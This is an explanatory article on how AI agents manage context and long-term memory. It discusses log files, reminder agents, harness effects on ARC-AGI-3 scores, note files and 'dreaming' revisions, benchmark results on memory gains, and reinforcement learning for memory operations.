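Compaction did reasonably well when a few documents held the answer, but no better than using no compaction when every detail mattered. It was at a disadvantage because the experimenters saved money by using the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries. An ordinary coding agent with the input in a file slightly outperformed the RLM on research and questions about code, so most of the benefit on those tasks seems to come from keeping the text out of the context window. Only the pairs task clearly needed the recursive design.

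Fox and colleagues applied the same idea to another long text, the agent's own history. In PRO-LONG, the harness appends every action to a log file, along with the agent's plan, its score and the resulting state of the game, without summarizing any of it. They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover, with a limit of 500 actions per game. A coding agent using GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. The average gain across the three models they tested was 18 points.

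The log's benefit depended heavily on the agent's ability to search it. With the log but only a tool for reading files, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1%, no better than the agent with full tools and no log. Text search raised this to 27.2% and Python to 38.3%. Some of the Python gain probably has little to do with memory, because the agents also used Python to simulate the games and plan moves. Keeping the log on disk also limits the damage from a poor summary. When the researchers made the harness compact the context at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log did no worse (44.3%, within the margin of error), while the agent without it got steadily worse.

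The log helped most where the current screen didn't show everything that mattered. In a maze game where the player steers two blocks at once, PRO-LONG scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. The log added little in games where the screen showed most of what mattered. In the dungeon game NetHack, it helped only a little in the first game. But when the agent kept the log over five games in a row, GPT-5.6's best result averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without it.

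A complete log keeps everything, but the agent can still fail to find what it needs. If it searches for "refund", it won't find a warning that mentions only "chargebacks", and it gets no sign that it has missed anything. It also has to think of searching in the first place. Games suit this method unusually well because every state is a small grid in a fixed format. Two weeks of work on a web shop would leave a much messier log. Complete logs also retain data nobody wanted to store, including passwords and customer data.

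### Reminding the agent at the right moment

An agent can also ignore a relevant fact that is already in its context, and more storage wouldn't help with that. Wu and colleagues at Meta call this failure "behavioral state decay". In their examples, an agent identifies a requirement but later violates it while fixing an unrelated bug, retries a command that has just failed, or treats an error as new after already diagnosing it.

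One approach adds a second agent to monitor the first. At fixed intervals, this memory agent reads the most recent steps and updates a small bank of notes with three parts: stable facts about the task, a record of what the working agent has tried and how it turned out, and an account of progress that the working agent never sees. It then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next call or adds nothing. Each reminder is included only in that call, so reminders don't accumulate in the context.

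Adding Claude Opus 4.6 as a memory agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. In one customer-service case described in The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, a customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's database listed him as a regular customer. Without the memory agent, the agent granted him compensation based on his claim. The memory agent reminded it to rely on the database.

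But Opus 4.6 is a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, so some of the gain may come from having a better model review the work. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, the gains shrank to 2.4 and 2.5 points. Those are probably better estimates of what timely reminders add by themselves, at least for a model that already forgets less.

Other tests support the idea that timing matters. According to The Decoder, showing the working agent the entire bank at every step worked less well than selective reminders, and reminding it at every step gave less consistent results. A drawback is that the memory agent sometimes presented guesses too confidently. A small open model used as the memory agent lowered the working agent's scores until the researchers trained it.

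### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The handling of context can make a large difference to performance, as one model's scores on one benchmark showed in September 2026. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that people can solve all of the games. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published the model's scores, which were 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls the Provider Adapter harness.

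With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra wrote these in a dense shorthand of its own, with coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. With the Provider Adapter, the harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort (the costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars):

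| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

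OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

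The scoring rule penalizes such forgetting heavily. For each level, it divides the number of actions a typical person needed by the number the model used, and squares the result. An agent that solved every level but took 25% more actions than a typical person would score 64%, close to Astra's result with the Standard harness. The 37-point gap could therefore reflect games that Astra failed to solve or games that it solved with some needless re-exploration, and the overall scores don't distinguish the two.

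It is also unclear which change caused the difference, because ARC Prize switched on both at once. Keeping a better record of past moves may account for a good part of it, though preserved reasoning is the more obvious explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter was still ahead by more than 60 points.

ARC Prize uses Astra's 62.7% to compare it with other companies' models because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra's 99.9% came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for its own models, so it would have an advantage over models that ran without them. TNW admits that it was among the outlets that compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although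 Sol's score came from the Standard harness and should be compared with 62.7%. The 99.9% is more informative for someone who wants to know what Astra can do in a product. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately.

Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points while the weights stayed the same. Both runs kept their memory in the harness, but one kept only the model's notes and the other kept more. Neither tested a model that stored what it learned about a game in its weights or in a lasting internal state, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory would work better there or in the harness.

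Astra's training also favored the Provider Adapter over the Standard harness. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained and long conversations summarized, as the Provider Adapter presents them. Astra's weights presumably contain considerable skill at using a history in that form, which the Standard harness gave it less chance to use. A model trained to work from its own short notes might close much of the gap without any change to the harness.

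## Notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra's notes had to last only until the end of a game. If an agent finishes the web shop's payment code and returns in the spring to add gift cards, its notes have to help with a job that nobody had planned when it wrote them. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the difficulty of deciding what is worth remembering before the model knows what comes next. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much such notes help by running the same agent with and without them.

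### From writing a note to revising it

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, organizes the subject around a life cycle of writing, consolidation, retrieval, revision and forgetting. For an agent that keeps files, the cycle can be divided into five steps, each of which may go wrong: the agent writes a note, the harness stores it, a later session retrieves it, the harness inserts it into the context, and the agent revises it when circumstances change.

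An agent can write down the wrong lesson. After its first morning at the web shop, the agent might have written, "The payment tests fail the first time you run them." This fits everything it saw but leaves out the message queue. In a later session, an agent following this note would run the tests twice, get the same errors both times, and perhaps start repairing code that works.

To store a note, the agent or the harness has to choose a file, a folder and a scope, such as one project or the whole company. If a correct note is stored in the wrong place, the agent is unlikely to find it in later sessions. For example, if the agent puts the line about the queue in a file called "refunds" because it was working on refunds at the time, it will have little reason to open that file when it works on gift cards.

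The simplest way to retrieve notes is to load all of them at the start, which works while they are short. Once they grow too long, the harness can search for notes that resemble the current task, or the model can read the file names and open those that seem relevant. Retrieval can do harm by missing a useful note or by loading a note for tasks it doesn't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule for repairing one kind of error could improve overall results when the harness retrieved it only for that kind of task, but cause losses when retrieved for every task. In 27 streams of tasks with Qwen models, matching rules to tasks worked better than sharing all the rules across tasks, and better than never updating the agent.

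Every note that the harness inserts leaves less room for the rest of the context. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's study, reports that loading too much memory in advance uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions.

An agent has to update its notes when the facts change. If the shop moves its queue to a hosted service, the note about starting the queue becomes wrong, and an agent that trusts it may spend an hour looking for a program that no longer exists. But an agent that revises too readily can delete a correct rule after one unlucky test run.

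### MemGPT and memory files

The usual design goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed an idea from operating systems. A computer has a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk, and the operating system moves data between them so that programs can use more data than fits in the fast memory. *MemGPT* treated the context window as the fast memory and storage outside the model as the disk. The model moved the data itself by calling functions that the harness provided.

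MemGPT's context contained fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model could edit, a summary of older messages, and the recent messages. The full message log and an archive for longer texts stayed outside the context, but the model could search them. When the context was nearly full, the harness inserted a warning so that the model could save what it needed before the harness removed the oldest messages. Packer and Wooders later founded Letta.

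Some current harnesses still give this kind of warning. AAIF's design guide *Agent memory* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can prompt the model to save important information in memory files before compaction, so that the model doesn't depend on the summary alone. Such a prompt would have given the web shop's agent a chance to copy the whole instruction about the refunds columns while it still had the original wording.

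Anthropic's current systems store memory in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services* explains that the company's memory tool keeps these files in a directory that lasts between conversations, in a location the developer chooses. In Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service from Anthropic, agents handle their memory with the same shell commands and code that they use for other work, as Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* explains. Several agents can share one store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of company-wide notes that agents can only read and notes for each user that they can also change.

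Language models probably work well with files because their training included so much command-line work. A model that can search, rename and merge source code can do the same with its notes, without being taught a special set of functions.

### Logs, facts, procedures and programs

The programming blog alexop sorts agent memory using CoALA, a scheme from researchers at Princeton. Working memory is what the agent has in view now, episodic memory is a record of what happened, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things. Claude Code keeps all of these in plain files and commands, without a special database.

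The kinds of memory differ in how much judgement they require and in how they go wrong. A log requires no judgement. It is hard to search, but it is the only kind that a later session can use to check the others.

A fact such as "start the queue before the payment tests" takes one line and helps immediately, but it goes out of date without any sign. A procedure covers several steps and the choices between them, such as how to test a refund from the customer's click to the bank's reply. Claude Code would keep a procedure in a skill file, and the model still has to carry it out correctly each time.

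The agent can avoid that last problem by saving a program. A short script that starts the queue, waits until it is ready and then runs the tests does the same thing on every run, and the agent can use it without rereading how it works. When the shop changes its queue, the script will probably stop with an error, so the agent will at least know that something is out of date.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) gives agents a job in which stored programs and data are useful. The agent forecasts demand for a fictional furniture retailer with stores in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each year it receives the past year's sales from one store, and older files disappear. It then submits forecasts for 75 combinations of product, city and year, including cities whose sales it can't currently see. The harness keeps the agent's workspace from year to year, so the agent can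 save one script that adds the new sales to a growing table and another that estimates how fast demand for each type of furniture grows. An agent that starts again each year has to estimate growth from a single year in a single store.

Every system in the study did better on this job with its memory than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best, averaging 0.84, where 1 is a perfect forecast. It averaged 0.36 when the experimenters wiped its memory before each year. These runs don't show how much of the improvement came from the scripts and how much came from just keeping the old sales figures.

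### How much memory adds

The comparison between 0.84 and 0.36 is the basis of the whole benchmark. Asawa and colleagues run each system on the same problems in two ways. In the stateful run, it keeps whatever it has learned from earlier problems. In the stateless run, it starts every problem with nothing. The gain on problem t is the difference between the two rewards:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

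A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare different tasks, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement that the system had:

normalized gain = (average stateful − average stateless) / (maximum − average stateless)

In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The table and column names are cryptic (reviews of electronics are in "g2_reviews", and the column for verified purchases is "vrf"). Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer without any queries earns 1, each query reduces the reward, and a wrong answer earns 0. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without, a gain of 0.346, or 43.6% of the 0.795 it could have gained.

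The other tasks are fixing bugs in two Python projects, mapping the radio channels in use on a band, estimating survival for a fictional disease from a series of biased studies, and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. These are some of the average gains over all six tasks:

| System | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
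| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

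With the notepad, the model updates a set of notes at every turn and receives them at the start of the next. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons that it updates after each problem. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and compacts it when necessary.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the results only partly support this. The full history did better than ACE, and better than the notepad with two of the three models. Mem0 did as well as the full history when both used the same model, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error. No system achieved much more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

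The result also depends on how short the tasks are. They have between 12 and 120 problems each, so an agent can keep all or most of its history in context. Notes contain only part of that history, so one would expect them to do worse than the full history when it fits. An agent with six months of work behind it can't fit its full history in context.

The gains are less precise than the margins suggest, because the experimenters ran each system without memory only once per task. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4 without memory scored 8.1 out of 19 in Mem0's setup and 10.0 in ACE's, although these should be nearly the same agent. Mem0 had the largest gain of any system on that task partly because its score without memory was low. With memory, it scored 11.1, below ACE's 11.6.

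### How memory misled the agents

On some tasks, memory made agents worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) without any memory, 115 with the notepad, and 340 with its full history in context. The opponent's style changes four times during the game, so an agent that has written down how to beat a player who calls every bet may keep using that strategy after the opponent starts playing differently.

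The database task directly tests whether an agent notices a change. After question 20, the experimenters alter the database in ways that let most old queries keep running. They add a column with the current prices of electronics but keep the old price column. They add another column that records verified purchases but fill it in for only 70% of the rows. They also add the suffix "_legacy" to one table's name and remove some of its rows. An agent that relies on its notes will often get a plausible but wrong number and no error message. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems stick to early, incorrect beliefs even after the feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

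They also describe agents that revised their conclusions too easily. In the furniture task, one agent scored 0.945, concluded that it had overestimated demand in New York, and cut its forecast for a king-size bed frame to almost no growth over five years. It then scored 0.936, concluded that it had underestimated demand, and raised the forecast for the same product to about 16% growth a year. Both revisions were based on tiny changes in one overall score, which could have had many other causes.

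In the disease task, an agent had the right notes but didn't use them. It had already seen three types of study that included information about family history and a protein marker when it reached one without those variables. It decided that the patient groups defined by those variables "don't apply here" and gave all 28 groups the same survival figures. It scored 0.005, about the same as the flat average would have. Better storage would not have helped, because the agent failed to connect the notes it already had with the task.

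### Learning new tasks and keeping old ones

An agent can improve at one kind of work by rewriting its notes in a way that makes it worse at another. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) measures the balance by average success over the whole stream of tasks. With T tasks, and R equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the agent should maximize the expected value of

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T

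Under this measure, forgetting keeps lowering an agent's score until the agent relearns what it forgot. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests, half about refunds and half about shipping, and succeeds at 60% of each. After 20 requests it rewrites its notes, which raises its success rate on refunds to 80% but lowers its rate on shipping to 30%. Over the remaining 80 requests, the expected result is eight more successes on refunds and twelve fewer on shipping. If the agent repairs the shipping notes after another 20 requests, the expected loss on shipping falls to three, for a net gain of five successes.

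Asawa and colleagues split their gain in a similar way. They call the gain on the first problem after each change in the environment "stability", because the agent has only its earlier experience to use there. They call the gain on all the other problems "plasticity". The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full history in context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, had almost no stable learning, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. The stability figures are based on little data because there are few first problems. The database task has only two, and the agent has no experience yet at one of them.

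*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) makes the balance between learning new tasks and preserving performance on earlier ones adjustable. Its method changes the harness as tasks arrive one after another, with 250 examples per task for learning, 50 for validation and 500 for the final test. One version favors new learning, and the other puts more weight on a constraint that protects performance on earlier tasks.

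| Stream of tasks | Version | Final average score | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Favors new learning | 76.10% | 0.40% |
| Text | Favors retention | 70.65% | 0.27% |
| Text and images | Favors new learning | 67.96% | 0.81% |
| Text and images | Favors retention | 68.92% | 0.22% |

On text, the cautious version scored more than five points lower and reduced forgetting by only 0.13 points, or about one test question in 770. Most of the gap in scores came from a single task, where it scored 82.6% against the other version's 96.0%. On the stream of text and images, it forgot less and scored slightly higher. Neither version forgot much in either stream, which supports the idea that text outside the weights is easier to protect. However, these streams supplied 250 labelled examples for each task, and an agent at the web shop doesn't get that many for each new kind of job.

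### What Anthropic's newer models write down

Asawa and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026, and newer models seem to use memory better. In its November study, Anthropic ran its own models on the benchmark's database questions. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it.

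If Anthropic kept the benchmark's scoring, these results can be compared with Claude Code's earlier scores of 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without. Memory added 0.346 to the earlier score but only 0.183 to Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 had less room to improve, though, and the share of the possible improvement that came with memory rose from 44% to 53%. The score without memory rose by 0.45, so most of the progress came from better exploration of an unfamiliar database from scratch. An agent that answered every question correctly would score 0.655 if it used about five queries per question, and 0.838 if it used between two and three.

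According to 杨's account, when Sonnet 4.6 got an answer wrong, it could only write down guesses about the reason. Opus 5 was the first model to work out why it had failed, test that explanation and then record a rule. Its memory file contained rules it had tested, earlier answers and warnings about traps in the data. When Anthropic told a model to write down only its failures, memory helped less, presumably because answers that worked are also worth keeping.

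The best-known part of the study compares two models playing *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player explores a map and earns badges by beating the leaders of gyms. Each model had a folder for its notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives the results after about 10,000 steps:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
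| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Length of the notes | almost 1 million characters | about 43,000 characters |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a separate file for each battle, item and character. These notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost. It didn't record its money or its position, which it could read off the screen at any time.

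More than a year of progress separates the models, and Fable 5 is better at planning and at much else that the game requires, so its short notes may not be why it won the badges. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that there was one run per model, so this is not a statistical comparison. The blogger qingze describes an earlier pair of runs from Anthropic in which the stronger model also kept the shorter notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had 10 files and three badges. Testing what the notes contributed would require giving Fable 5's notes to the weaker model, or taking them away from Fable 5.

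The 17 steps the agent spent filing are better evidence, because they show directly that keeping too much wastes steps. But they are less than 0.2% of the run, so the agent would have to lose time to notes like these in many other places to explain a difference of three badges.

### Reviewing notes between sessions

During a session, an agent has to write notes before the outcome is clear. Afterwards, more information is available and there is time to revise them. Researchers at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses the idle periods between interactions to reorganize what it has in its context. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) explains how Anthropic applies the same idea to memory. Between sessions, a model rereads its logs, corrects its notes and writes new ones, without any change to its weights. Anthropic calls this "dreaming",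 by analogy with the way the brain is thought to replay recent experience during sleep.

杨 lists five jobs for the process: correcting notes, building linked pages of knowledge, choosing the most valuable items to load at the start of every session, arranging memory around a particular goal, and filling gaps left by earlier sessions. Anthropic also offers it to developers as a research preview. According to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*, developers decide how often it runs and whether to apply the changes automatically or review them first.

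An episode from *Pokémon Red* shows how a correction can work. The player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. Near the western entrance is a ledge that the player can jump down but not climb back up. Claude used the Pokémon Center beside this entrance, a building where players heal their team, as a landmark, but it had written in its notes that the building was on the eastern side. Whenever it walked out of the building, it therefore believed it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous city, and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

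Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder of notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

This comparison is more convincing than the one of badges, because the model and the situation were the same and the main difference was the review of the notes. It is still a single case that Anthropic chose to publish. It also compares a wrong note with a corrected one, so it measures the damage from an error. An agent with no note about the building might have crossed the mountain as easily as the agent with the corrected note.

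The process can also create new notes from existing documents. Anthropic gave Claude about 350,000 internal documents (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. According to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással" kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), Claude turned them into a wiki of linked pages over 128 sessions and kept refining it. Success on a test of 25 questions rose from 13% to 48%.

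Portfolio presents this as the benefit of having the wiki. IT之家 reports that the 13% came after two sessions of dreaming and the 48% after 128, so the figures show the benefit of more dreaming. Each doubling of the number of sessions added about six points on average. Over 128 sessions, the documents average about 3.3 million tokens per session, more than a model can hold in its context at once, so the model presumably had to choose what to read closely. Even with the finished wiki, more than half of the questions were unanswered or answered badly.

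IT之家 reports that adding a search tool to the wiki raised the overall score from 54% to 61%. In a separate test on documents about company mergers, Claude correctly answered 87% of the questions that required connecting several sources when it used its wiki, and 73% when it searched the documents directly. One would expect a wiki to help most with such questions, because the sources have already been connected before the question is asked.

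Search needs no preparation, whereas agents must spend many sessions reading and writing before they can get answers from the wiki. Portfolio notes that maintaining memory uses considerable computing power. A company whose agents consult the same documents every day can easily spread that computation over many uses. The web shop's agent may never return to half of what it learned, so it would benefit much less from the same computation.

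### Context collapse

Rewriting can also destroy good notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent tested on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps. A model rewrote the agent's notes in full after each step. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any notes.

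They call this "context collapse". It resembles what happened to the instruction about the refunds columns, but it can be much more sudden. When a model rewrites the whole file, nothing prevents it from writing a very short one. A milder version is harder to notice, because each rewrite may drop only one exception or example and still read well.

Their remedy is ACE, the system in the table above. It keeps lessons as separate entries. The model proposes additions and changes to single entries, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook. A bad update can then damage only a few lines, though this doesn't ensure that the notes are useful. Zhang and Hu's team reported good results with ACE, but it did poorly in the tests by Asawa and colleagues, where it cost more than any other system and gained less than half as much as simply keeping the history. On the radio task, it learned almost nothing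 in 90 rounds.

Dreaming also rewrites notes, so it could cause the same damage. In the Mt. Moon case, the model could compare the notes with the original log, whereas the model that shortened 18,282 tokens to 122 was working from its own earlier notes. A later session can at least use the log to restore what an earlier one removed, which suggests keeping the logs even after the notes seem finished.

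An agent can correct a mistake by rereading its logs only if the logs contain some evidence of it. If the web shop's owner says in a phone call that columns may now be renamed, the agent will still find only the old instruction in its logs, however often it rereads them.

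## Training a model to manage its own memory

In most of the systems described so far, the model decides what to write down using judgement from its general training and a developer's instructions. A developer can also train that judgement directly. The notes and summaries stay outside the model, but the skill of choosing what to write, fetch, shorten and delete goes into the weights. At the web shop, the fact about the message queue would still be kept in a file, but training would make the model more likely to write it there.

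### Memory operations as actions

Reinforcement learning suits this because nobody has to define a good note in advance. A model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. *Memory as Action* (2025) writes the set of possible actions as

A = A_task ∪ A_mem

where A_task contains ordinary actions, such as running a search, and A_mem contains edits to the agent's own working memory. An edit lists the records to remove and supplies text to replace them. At the next step, the model sees whatever the edit left behind.

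The idea of training an agent to manage its own memory predates language-model agents. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) gave a simple learning agent actions for changing its memory and an extra reward for keeping rare observations. Memory-R1 (2025) trains a model to add, update or delete entries in a memory store, or to leave the store unchanged. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the model earns a reward only when the updated memory helps with a later task. In *Mem-α* (2025), a model edits a store in the same way while reading a series of conversations, and its reward depends partly on how well a separate process answers questions from the finished store.

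### A note at step 5 and a result at step 200

Suppose the web shop's agent reads the instruction about the refunds columns at step 5 and can either copy it into its notes or not. At step 60, the harness clears the original message from the context, and at step 200, the agent has to decide whether to rename the columns. The attempt scores 1 if the finance export still works and 0 if it breaks.

In eight training attempts, the agent writes the note four times and succeeds in three of those. It skips the note four times and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.5. A common method called GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5 (leaving out a scaling factor):

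note written: 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1

note skipped: 1 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1

Training therefore uses the final result to raise the probability that the model writes the note, given the context at step 5. This works even though the message had left the context by step 200, because the training software records what the model could see at every step.

This signal is noisy because every other action in a successful attempt also gets +0.5, including a pointless search at step 90. The undeserved credit averages out over enough attempts, but if a note raised success only from 50% to 55%, it would take about 800 attempts with the note and 800 without it to distinguish its effect clearly from chance. A long task contains hundreds of choices like this. *InfoMem* (2026) describes a related problem in which two attempts with the same correct answer earn the same reward even if one produced a much more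 useful memory.

Some training methods also give less credit to actions further from the result. If credit shrank by 1% per step, the note at step 5 would get about 14% of the credit that the last action gets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping this reduction small for memory, since a stored item may first become useful 100 steps later. Training is also harder because, as *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes, a model that learns to summarize differently changes what it will see later, so the rest of its behaviour has to keep adapting to those changes.

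### MemAgent and MEM1

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion weights to read documents far longer than their context window of about 8,000 tokens. The harness gives the model a question, a 5,000-token piece of the document and a memory of 1,024 tokens. The model rewrites the memory, then gets the next piece. After the last piece, it answers from the memory alone. Training applies the reward for the final answer equally to every rewrite that led to it.

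MemAgent's training documents were about 60,000 tokens long. The larger model answered 80.5% of questions correctly with documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% with documents of 3.5 million. The longest documents require about 700 memory rewrites, so each rewrite must have preserved the necessary facts more than 99.9% of the time. A version of the same base model built for million-token windows fell from 60.2% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. Without reinforcement learning, reading and rewriting still beat the ordinary model, but its scores fell substantially as the documents grew. Much of MemAgent's stability therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning.

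Unlike the web shop's agent, MemAgent receives the question before it starts reading, so it can discard anything irrelevant to the question.

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025) applied a similar method to agents that search for information. After each search, the model writes a passage that combines what it has found with its reasoning about what to do next, and the harness soon deletes older material. The model had 7 billion weights and trained on two questions at a time. In tests with 16 questions at a time, it performed 3.5 times as well as an ordinary model twice its size, which used 3.7 times as much memory. Among the baselines whose performance hadn't collapsed at that length, the one with the lowest memory use needed only 1.27 times as much as the MEM1 model.

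### Memory tools without the training

*The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more decisions to the model. Its system, StateLM, has tools for searching a long text, reading parts of it, taking notes and deleting earlier messages from its own context. Claude Opus 4.1 produced about 3,300 example runs with these tools. The researchers kept the runs in which Claude reached a correct answer and deleted old text in time, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. They trained two of these models further with reinforcement learning.

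On questions about novels, the ordinary 14-billion-weight model scored 77.9% with a window of 128,000 tokens. After imitation training, it scored 84.2% with a quarter of that window. The untrained model, given the same tools and detailed instructions, answered at most 30% of questions about long documents correctly, far fewer than it did without tools. Untrained models with the tools often failed because they let their context overflow.

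An untrained model with 235 billion weights used the tools well, however. It scored 55.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents, compared with 51.3% for the trained 14-billion-weight model. Special training thus gave a small model roughly the skill that a much larger one already had. (The ordinary small model scored only 5.5%, but the inputs averaged more than four times its window, so this says little about training.)

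Nearly all of StateLM's improvement came from imitating Opus 4.1. Reinforcement learning added between 0.1 and 2.9 points to its scores, and most of these gains were within the variation between runs.

### How much of the gain comes from better memory

Context-Folding, in which an agent replaces a finished sub-task with a brief summary, allows a more detailed comparison. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained one 36-billion-weight model with several ways of handling its history. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from software projects. The scores are percentages before and after reinforcement learning:

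| How the agent handles its history | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 32,000 tokens | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Keeps everything | 327,000 tokens | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summarizes when full | 32,000 tokens | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folds sub-tasks | 32,000 tokens | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Folds sub-tasks, with extra training signals | 32,000 tokens | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

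On the research questions, the folding tools alone raised the small-window agent's score by 13.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning then added 14.7 points. But it also added 16.0 points to the score of the agent with the same window and no memory tools, so most of the 14.7-point gain probably came from learning to search better. On the software problems, training added 7.2 points to the folding agent's score and 4.4 to that of the agent without memory tools. Better use of memory may explain the difference.

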